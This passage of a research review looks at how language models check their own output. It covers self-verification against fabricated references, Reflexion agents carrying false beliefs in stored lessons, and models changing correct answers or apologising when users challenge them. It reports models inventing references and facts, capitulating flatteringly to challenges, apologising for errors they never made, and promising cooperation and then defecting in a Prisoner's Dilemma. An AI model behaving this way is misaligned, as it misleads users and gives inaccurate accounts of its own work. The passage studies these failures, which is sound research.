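Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model that is now very old. These are the averages for 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city:

| Version of the list | True names | False names | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
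| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step variant removed 77% of the false names (about 127 across all 56 questions), but also 36% of the true ones (about 12). Nearly two thirds of the remaining names were false. The model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, so we should expect it to wrongly contradict up to 30% of the true names, which is close to the observed loss.

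On harder list questions, such as naming Mexican animated horror films, the factored variant reduced false items from an average of 4.05 to 1.52 per question and kept nearly all the true ones (0.52 of 0.55).

The researchers also had the model write biographies, and an automatic checker estimated what share of the facts had support. Multiplying that share by the average number of facts gives approximate counts:

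| Version of the biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Comparing each answer with the draft in a separate step halved the unsupported facts but also removed about 5% of the supported ones. Perplexity AI, which searches the web, still did better on the rarest facts. This matters for references because many concern obscure work.

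Dhuliawala and colleagues measured fabrication only in the final version, not in the model's next reply. But the method could affect that reply by changing the context. A programmer can keep only the final version in the conversation, so that the next request follows a history with fewer false items. This is close to deleting the fabrication, and it requires no apology from the model. A user who types "write some verification questions and answer them" into an ordinary chat gets something like the joint variant instead, and the false draft stays in the context.

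### Asking who wrote an invented paper

A question about Bloomberg's birthplace has a true answer that can contradict the draft, but a question about an invented paper has no true answer, so the model may just invent more details. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by asking who wrote a paper several times. The model should name the same authors each time it is asked if it has learned about the paper, and the names should vary if it is guessing.

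The researchers had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a web search found it. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. They then asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who had written each paper, and had it estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. For one title, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles and two others in another, with no overlap. For comparison, they asked the model ten times whether each paper existed and counted the share of "yes" answers.

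They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC (also written AUROC). Take one real and one invented reference at random. Then

AUC = P(the real one scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.878 with the questions about authors and 0.887 with the plainest direct question. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Combining the two methods worked best for all three models.

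An AUC of about 0.88 is compatible with a cutoff that keeps 80% of the real titles and 20% of the invented ones. Applied to GPT-4's 1,000 titles, such a cutoff would keep 426 real titles and 94 invented ones. The invented share would fall from 47% to 18%, a large improvement but still too high for a bibliography.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Conversely, a model may recognise a real paper but fail to recall who wrote it, so the check discards a good reference.

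The more recent audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten commercial models. It also trained a simple classifier to spot invented references from their text alone. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on models left out of its training. The two studies used different references, so we can't compare the scores closely. But the results suggest that a model could do fairly well at Agrawal and colleagues' direct questions by judging whether a title looks invented, without remembering anything about the paper.

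### How well newer models audit themselves

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested self-checking on 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their benchmark, MirageBench, tests for invented claims about the user. Each model received three facts about an imaginary person, for example that she is a software engineer, climbs rocks and has a cat. It then did tasks such as writing her a dating profile or describing her home.

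The researchers call a claim *over-inference* if it has no basis in the three facts or rests only on a stereotype. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the claims, and a human annotator agreed with it on 95% of a sample of 400. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were over-inference. The tasks partly explain these high rates. Describing an unseen home requires some invention, and the rate for that task was 57.8%, compared with 27.0% for choosing a birthday present.

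Each model then classified the claims in its own response. Its context contained that draft, as in the joint variant, but also the three facts, which were all the evidence the task required.

The AUC for this self-audit ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored 0.80. An AUC of 0.80 means that if we pick one response from the half with more over-inference and one from the half with less, the self-audit reports more over-inference in the first about 80% of the time. A self-audit could help a user decide which responses to check first, but these figures don't show how well it identifies false claims within a response.

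Comparing different models' audits of their own claims can mislead. Qwen3-8B labeled only 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge labeled 48.7%, the highest rate among the 12 models. GPT-5.5 labeled 46.4%, and the judge labeled 38.5%. Models that flagged less over-inference in their own claims tended to have more of it according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others. If so, a model may flag more over-inference only because it applies a stricter standard.

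When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge found errors in just 0.7–4.6% of the claims. The models could leave out anything doubtful, but a request for a dating profile discourages such omissions. Much of the invention seems to depend on what the user asks for.

A pilot tracked language models' notes about a user over eight conversation rounds. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferences to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. The prompt told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable, but the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first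 time. The pilot covered only two imaginary users, but it shows how an unsupported claim can persist in the context when nothing prompts the model to check it.

### Separate checks on newer models

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Chain-of-Verification on several models from 2024 and 2025 in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using about 100 questions per test. Average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, but telling the models to reason step by step raised it to 83.3%. On CommonSenseQA, Chain-of-Verification lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%. The gains were larger in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer again. For factual questions, these results don't show that separate verification helps more than step-by-step reasoning.

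*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them.

| Type of review | Errors found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished text only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

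On F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, the fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session but did not clearly beat a single review. Song first reported a broader advantage but withdrew that claim after finding that it came from one of three runs. The comparison also mixes languages, because the fresh sessions reviewed the Korean texts in English and the others in Korean.

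A fresh session reviewed the first draft of Song's own manuscript and found 15 errors, but missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the draft's 15 references. A later session that focused on the references found those names. A general request to review a text may therefore leave its references unchecked, even when the reviewing model can't see the original conversation.

Models also have trouble with false statements they did not write. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether passages contained planted factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. An "uncertain" answer earned half a point, so a model could score 50% by always giving it. Models did even worse at locating and correcting the errors. When the passages described people or things that did not exist, Gemini 3.1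 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" in English instead of identifying the fabrication. That answer would still be a useful warning to someone checking a reference.

### When a separate question brings back the same error

A fresh session removes the draft from the context, but the same model still produces the answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checking answers about medical images favoured their own answers over those of other models, especially when their own were wrong. The pattern is less clear in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble rejecting its own wrong answers, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so those errors may just have been hard to detect.

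Training can make a model give a false answer more consistently. When reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, it also reinforces the reasoning behind it, including any false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements in six open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose a false statement of their own after training had reinforced it. The increase was only 0.2 points for false statements about questions left out of training.

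The models learned false statements almost as strongly when they had retracted them as when they had not. So a model can correct itself during training and still become more likely to repeat the error later. The effect is modest, and choosing a false option in a test is different from volunteering it in conversation. But an error learned this way could recur in several separate sessions, and Agrawal and colleagues' test would then misclassify it as knowledge.

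Outside evidence avoids this problem and fits easily into the third step. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that splits medical answers into claims, checks each against published guidelines, and revises the answer. An audit found 284 fabrications in the first answers. After correction, 32 answers, or 1.7%, still contained a genuine error. The checks were also sometimes wrong. In 113 cases, two separate checkers both rejected a claim that the audit upheld.

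A bibliographic database can provide the outside evidence for checking references. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), two major AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed flagged references to human reviewers.

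## Reflexion: written lessons carried into the next attempt

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both end with a corrected answer. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) measured what happens on the next attempt. After each failure, a model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again, with no change to its weights.

The method works as a loop:

1. The model attempts the task.
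2. An evaluator, such as a test program, a simple rule or an answer key, decides whether the attempt failed.
3. If it did, the model reads the attempt and the verdict, then writes a *reflection*, a short diagnosis with a new plan.
4. The software stores the reflection, keeping only the latest one to three.
5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the stored reflections in the context.

Some of the tests used ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. In one task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It takes the mug from desk 1, where the game's text also lists a lamp. It then goes to desk 2 and writes that it has found a lamp there, although the game lists none, and the attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it failed because it searched in the wrong order, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt, it goes to desk 1 and succeeds.

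The reflection never mentioned the imaginary lamp, and its diagnosis was doubtful, but the lesson still worked because it included a fact the game had supplied.

With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated attempts. Without them, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, with 22% of tasks still ending in what Shinn and colleagues call hallucination. Often the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up. Reflection removed almost all of these failures, which is the best evidence in this section that a written lesson can reduce something like fabrication. But the agent also learned more about where things were with each attempt, whereas a model that has invented a reference learns nothing comparable about the literature by trying again.

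### What feedback the agent received

Reflexion became well known for scoring 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 answering once. For each problem, the model wrote up to six tests, and the software ran the program against them and reported any failures back to the model. The model never saw the tests used for scoring.

Reflexion depends on the quality of the tests the model writes for itself. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, slightly below GPT-4's 80.1%.

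Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections one at a time to find out which part of the method mattered. They used 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| What GPT-4 used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither tests nor reflections | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

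Reflecting without test results made the model worse, because it could not identify correct programs and kept editing them. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning tasks. Test results without a written diagnosis did not help either. Each eight-point difference amounts to four problems, so chance could explain some of this pattern.

Another comparison comes close to histories C and B. On 100 HotpotQA questions, one version of the agent reread its last failed attempt, and another also wrote a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by eight percentage points more than rereading alone. But the software used the answer key to decide when to retry, as RCI did. The model was also given the relevant source text, so it only had to reason about it correctly.

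### Fourteen notes about a tomato

A stored reflection can also carry an error into later attempts. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use the term *memory confabulation* for when an agent writes a false belief about the task into its memory and keeps acting on it, even though the correct task description appears again at every restart. They studied public logs in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 household tasks. In 50 of the tasks, it failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

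They measured how often the notes repeated themselves with the *Reflection Repetition Rate*:

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections − 1)

A near-copy is a reflection with a text similarity of at least 0.85 to an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near-copies, the near-copy rate is 3/4. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or more, as it was for 16 of the 50 tasks.

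One of these tasks was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Across the 16 frozen tasks, none of the 121 reflections named the right object.

Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as confabulated if it does not name the target object. The omission is a weak sign of fabrication, because a note such as "I should have searched the cabinets first" leaves out the object without saying anything false. The tomato case is better evidence because the agent named a different object. An agent can also name the right object and still invent the cause of the failure.

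The repetition rate also tracks only exact repeats, whether or not they are errors, so it is high for an agent that repeats a correct lesson and low for one that invents a new wrong explanation each time.

Frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of attempts was 0.81. Part of that correlation comes from how repetition is measured, because a longer series of reflections gives each new one more chances to match an earlier one. Since the other 34 tasks averaged 1.5 attempts, about half or more of them probably had only one reflection, which makes the formula divide by zero.

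### Wiping the memory

To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 frozen tasks again, clearing the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so the researchers conclude that those tasks were too hard for it with or without memory.

Their own table makes this conclusion doubtful. It lists how many attempts each of the 16 frozen tasks took in the original logs, from 2 to 14, which means the agent eventually solved them all, 12 within ten attempts. But the table's last row gives the original result as 0 of 16 solved. The individual figures are probably correct, because they add up to 121, the number of reflections, and average 7.6. If so, the agent solved 12 of these tasks within ten attempts with the supposedly harmful memory, and only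 two without it.

The comparison does not show that the memory helped, either. The runs without memory were new, while the others came from old logs, so differences in the model version or the software could explain some of the gap.

It would also be strange for an agent to complete a task about a mug after writing 14 notes about a tomato. The researchers may have matched some logs to the wrong task names, in which case the agent was right to write about a tomato. This is speculation, but it would also explain why 121 reflections omitted the right object. Someone could check it against the public logs.

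### Replacing the diagnosis with a list of failures

Dixit and colleagues blame the confabulation on feedback that reports only success or failure. Their remedy is a program that searches the record of the attempt for actions that the agent repeated or that got the reply "Nothing happens". The reflection prompt then lists these failures, and the model has to explain them without substituting its own interpretation.

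With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so some of the rise in reflections naming the right object was almost guaranteed. The total of 156 is also puzzling, because ten attempts per task and the successes in the table should have produced at most about 137 reflections.

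The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it had also solved with no memory. The third was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and the agent had been following a search plan that didn't fit the room. Listing the failed action led it to look for another lamp, and it solved the task in four attempts. This is a plausible example of specific feedback correcting a false belief, but it is only one task.

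GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat stronger model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections under the ordinary Reflexion prompt, but it solved only two tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 with no memory. Its notes sometimes caused a new problem. For example, it copied the text of its plans into the game as actions and got "Nothing happens" in response.

### Specific feedback and pass-or-fail feedback

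Dixit and colleagues also compared the logs across kinds of task. The memory froze in 55 of 67 shopping tasks (82%) and 16 of 50 household tasks (32%), where the agent learned only that it had failed. In coding, where it saw which test had failed, the memory froze in 4 of 23 problems (17%). Their 46% figure for HotpotQA isn't comparable because it is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly.

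The order fits their explanation, but shopping, housework and coding differ in many ways besides the feedback they give. The difference between 32% and 17% is also small enough to be due to chance.

Their direct test in coding is no more convincing. They gave the model the exact failed test and the type of error on the four frozen problems. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the model solved two problems at the first attempt and so wrote no reflections, which they counted as zero repetition. On the other two problems, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The model solved two of the four problems, as before, but the paper's text lists one of those two as a failure.

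The Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it varied the feedback while keeping the problems the same. A failed test gives the model new information about the program.

### Reflections in a fixed format

Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tried to improve reflections by controlling their form. The model had to assign the first serious error to one of five categories (looking in the wrong passage, missing a link between facts, hallucination, faulty inference or wrong format) and write a rule for correcting it. Software blocked any word that would have broken the required structure.

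Zhou tested this on 100 HotpotQA questions with the small model Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 50% with free-text reflections and 38% with the fixed format. With the fixed format, the model missed 23 questions it had answered correctly with free-text reflections, and correctly answered 11 it had missed. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

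In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model chose "wrong format" as the diagnosis. In 58 cases, it then repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of attempts. Requiring the model to choose a diagnosis from a list did not ensure that it would look for the real cause.

Some of these diagnoses were correct, though. One question was over how many centuries a set of dwellings had been built. The agent answered "Three", and the software rejected this because the answer key was "three centuries". The free-text reflection correctly identified the phrasing as the only problem, yet the agent answered "Three" again. The fixed-format reflection gave the exact answer to write, and the agent succeeded.

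In another case, the feedback itself was wrong. The agent was asked which band had more members, Lawson or American Music Club. It correctly answered Lawson, but the software read its answer as "..." and reported a failure. In its next reflection, the agent wrote that it had missed clues and that American Music Club probably had more members. A model told only that it has failed may invent a reason, even when it was right. This time the agent checked the text again and kept its answer.

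### Lessons from bad luck on current models

The agents in most of these experiments are weak by current standards. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether 11 recent models draw false lessons from failures that were nobody's fault. Each of 256 invented scenarios had a recurring task, two tools, and a long log showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, the agent chose the more reliable tool, but it happened to fail. The model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the last run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

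The new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when its context included the lesson, and in 0.4% when an irrelevant note took the lesson's place. Both groups had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the written lesson made the difference. This design is much stronger than comparing old logs with new runs.

Results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Worse tool, irrelevant note | Worse tool, lesson from the failure |
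|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% |

In one scenario, Opus 5.5 wrote that an occasional failure was expected and did not show that the choice had been wrong. Because each model read only its own lessons, the experiment can't show whether the best models wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones.

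Not every switch was a clear mistake, because in half of the scenarios the log did not show whether one failure made another more likely. An agent in those scenarios might reasonably suspect that the tool had broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points there and 4 in the scenarios whose logs ruled this out.

The wording of the request for a lesson also mattered. The original prompt, from the ReasoningBank system, had separate instructions for successes and failures, and the one for failures was worded as if something needed fixing. Nakayashiki replaced both with a single instruction that let the model write that nothing needed to change. The share of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. The study doesn't separate the effect of the neutral wording from that of the option to leave the method alone. Still, the result suggests that asking a model what it did wrong can lead it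 to report a mistake it didn't make, much as asking models to find faults led them to abandon right answers in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

### Keeping the record and discarding the lesson

Written lessons still help on average. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared Reflexion with ReAct, an agent method that does not store lessons, using three recent open models on household, shopping and science tasks. Reflexion scored higher in all nine combinations of model and task, averaging 52.9% success to ReAct's 40.6%, although one of the differences was only 0.3 points. It helped even in shopping, where Shinn and colleagues had stopped their test after four attempts because they saw no improvement.

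Wang and colleagues focused more on what happens when an agent keeps its lessons for later tasks. A false lesson leads to mistaken actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it may then draw the same false lesson from the record. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the record. In their alternative, the agent keeps the records of what happened, writes a new lesson for each task when one seems useful, and discards it afterwards.

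| Model and tasks | Lesson discarded | Lesson stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding lessons helped in all four cases, and it helped the weaker model far more. In a conversation about sources, the equivalent would be to keep the search results and discard the model's explanation of why it cited a false paper. None of these studies tested this with references.

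More capable agents also store false beliefs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours, with text files as their only memory between hourly restarts. One agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed anywhere, but later managed to place it from a greater height. The agents rarely deleted anything they wrote. When the researchers removed a false belief from an agent's notes, the agent did better on a later test.

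A model can recognise the truth and still follow a false memory. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose stored examples linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new arithmetic problem mentioned Tuesday but explicitly ruled out the doubling. The agent worked out that the right answer was 61 and still answered 122. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows the difference between recognising an error and changing the answer more clearly than most of the logs do.

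In a preliminary experiment, *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that free-form lessons often helped with similar tasks but caused errors in cases where they did not apply. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. The paper proposes a system that tests each lesson before storing it, using the target task, cases near the limits of where the lesson applies, and old tasks.

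## Apologies after a user's challenge

Reflexion's agents got feedback on their failures from software. In an ordinary chat, the feedback comes from the user, who often just asks a doubtful question and may be wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such challenges in 67,640 short conversations. Ten models answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, law and logical fallacies, and then received one of five challenges. On average, they changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

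The 46% covers all five challenges, and the wording made a large difference. A plain "Are you sure?" led the models to change 27% of their answers and lowered their accuracy by 8 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" led them to change 57% and lowered it by 23 points. As in the later experiments by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, the models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but accuracy fell because they had more right answers to begin with.

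Laban and colleagues also searched the replies for words such as "sorry" and "apologize". Models that apologised more often tended to change more answers (their figures give a correlation of about 0.73 across the ten models), but there were large exceptions. Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% of its conversations and changed its answer in 56.5%. Cohere's Command-XL apologised in 43.0% and changed its answer in only 14.7%, so it must have apologised and kept its answer in at least 28%.

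### Does the apology do the damage?

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, suspected that apologising leads a model to give wrong answers. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, then repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" In one example, the model correctly picks the option that Canada is independent. When asked if it is sure, it apologises for the confusion and switches to the option that Canada is part of the United Kingdom.

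The idea fits how these models work, because once "I apologize for the error" is in the context, repeating the same answer would be an odd continuation. Similarly, a model that has started with "No" goes on to justify it. Krishna and colleagues therefore tried two follow-ups that were less likely to prompt an apology.

| Follow-up | Replies that began with an apology | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 100% | fell from about 70% to about 45% |
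| The same question again | 44% | rose from 69.1% to 74.2% |
| The same question, with a request for more facts | 0% | rose from 68.7% to 73.7% |

Both rewordings avoided the loss, but they removed the challenge along with the apology, so either could have caused the loss. The second and third rows also suggest that the apology was not the main cause, since repeating the question still produced an apology in 44% of replies, yet accuracy rose about as much as it did with no apologies. The apology could still be the main cause if the apologies came mostly where the first answer was wrong.

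Laban and colleagues have further evidence that apologies matter less than they seem to. They trained five versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on conversations in which the model kept right answers and corrected wrong ones directly. All five almost stopped apologising. In three of them, the accuracy lost after a challenge fell from 9.5 points to between 3.8 and 6.1. In the other two, which were trained on only one kind of question, it rose to 17.3 and 19.4 points. Training changes much more than whether a model apologises, so this isn't a clean test either, but it does show that a model can stop apologising and still give up more right answers than before.

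### 32,340 replies to a challenge

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, counted how often an apology comes with a changed claim. They wrote 210 questions in seven fields, from health to history, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Each model answered every question once. The researchers then challenged that same answer in several ways, such as by disputing the fact, the evidence or the model's competence, and at three levels of force. This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies from 14 models.

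Another model labelled each reply separately for what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how the tested model treated the user, and what support it offered. It also recorded whether the reply contained an explicit apology. The tested model apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in 85% of replies, and kept its claim in 65%. It softened the claim in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

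An apology appeared in 32.7% of replies. Of those, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. Put in terms of 1,000 replies:

| | Claim kept | Claim changed |
|---|---|---|
| With an apology | 192 | 135 |
| Without an apology | 458 | 215 |

The odds that a model kept its claim were about 1.42 to 1 with an apology and 2.13 to 1 without. Alnasser and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.66, where 1 would mean no association, and a Cramér's V of 0.09, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). With so many replies, chance can't explain the difference, but an apology is little help in predicting whether a model kept its claim. Anyone guessing from the apology alone would do best to guess "kept" in both cases, and most of the changed claims (215 of 350) came with no apology.

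Two features of the study make even this figure hard to interpret. First, the labels for what happened to the claim were noisy, which makes a real association look weaker. The labelling model agreed with a human annotator on 71% of them, and two humans agreed with each other on 69%, differing mostly on whether a claim had been softened. Second, the figure pools models that behaved very differently. When Grok 4.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B changed theirs more often than not. Most of these models were also unusually likely or unlikely to change their claims in general, so part of the association may reflect differences between models rather than a link between apology and change within any one model.

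The force of the challenge had a clearer effect on how often models apologised. They did so in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges such as "I don't think that's quite right", 33.1% of replies to medium ones, and 42.4% of replies to strong ones such as "That's completely false". The challenged answer was the same each time. Models did not become correspondingly more likely to change their claims, so a user who challenges an answer more forcefully can expect more apologies but not many more corrections.

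The researchers challenged every answer, whether or not it was right, and about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right. The models were therefore usually correct to keep their claims and mistaken to apologise. In one conversation, a user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model agrees with the user, repeats that it fell in 1989 and apologises "for the error", though it had made none. The 58.7% therefore doesn't measure how often models repeat false claims after apologising for them. ChatGPT apologised to the lawyer Steven Schwartz in the same way, without changing its claim, but the cases it had given him were invented.

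On factual questions, challenges that asked for evidence, such as "That's baseless", made models keep their claim 4.8 points more often than the average challenge did. Keeping a claim is reasonable when it is true, but it would be a problem if the user were disputing an invented reference. The study did not test that case.

### Longer arguments and valid corrections

Alnasser and colleagues stopped after one reply. Marvin Slepian and his colleagues continued for longer, repeating false statements to seven older models, according to the University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a press release about research in *Scientific Reports*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, where invented references are also most common. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement,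 a failure the researchers call "reverberation". A model that withdraws a false claim in one turn may therefore accept it again later.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance. A model that always gave way when challenged would also score 100%, so this result is weaker support for challenging a model than it seems.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, the user's correction is always valid. The user makes an ambiguous request and clarifies it in a later message. The researchers checked whether two Gemini 2.5 models acknowledged the correction and whether they revised their work.

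| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

In coding, at least 7% of replies acknowledged the correction without acting on it. In writing, at least 10% made the change without acknowledging the correction. The researchers think code is harder to revise because an early assumption affects its whole structure. But these gaps between acknowledging a correction and acting on it are small, and the models usually did change their work when the user was right and supplied the missing information. A user who says "that paper does not exist" does not supply such information.

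### From apology to the next move

An apology often implies that the speaker will behave differently next time. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether this holds for language models. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both players get 2 penalty points if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

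The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, and if so wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason such as "repair trust". After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. The experiment without compensation produced 8,160 such games. This table gives the share in which the first player cooperated after a round in which it had defected:

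| Model | It alone had defected, apologised | Both had defected, apologised | Both had defected, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and then cooperated. There were hardly any games without an apology, so we can't tell whether apologising made a difference. When only Claude had defected, it then cooperated in 73% of games if it apologised and 41% if it did not. When both players had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised.

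Mistral also apologised when it had done nothing wrong. In 30 games, the researchers told each copy that it had cooperated and the other player had defected, and gave it no earlier history. Both copies apologised and then defected in every game. In this situation too, Claude cooperated less often when it apologised (48% of games) than when it did not (68%).

Some of the broken promises may have come from mistakes about the rules. In several messages Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing option A, which meant defecting. In another game it correctly proposed option B but then chose A.

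In a second experiment, players could back an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty points, but doing so did not reliably predict what came next. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 games and Gemini in 8 of 30, and both players cooperated in all of those games. Claude took on points in 14 games, but both players cooperated in only 3 of them, compared with 9 of the 16 games in which it apologised without taking on points. Mistral took on points in all 30 games and then defected in 12.

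This experiment tests whether players' words predict their actions, not whether those words reduce fabrication. If anything, an apology should be easier to act on in this game than after a fabricated citation, because a player that "means" to cooperate only has to pick the right option, not find a real paper. Ufeoshi and colleagues let the players choose whether to apologise, so the figures aren't evidence that apologising caused any of the cooperation.

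### What apologies do to users

Apologies may influence the person more than the model. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the chat logs of 36 undergraduates between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of how much a student used it the following week, with a coefficient of 30.75. The next strongest, asking it to apply a theory, had a coefficient of 17.52.

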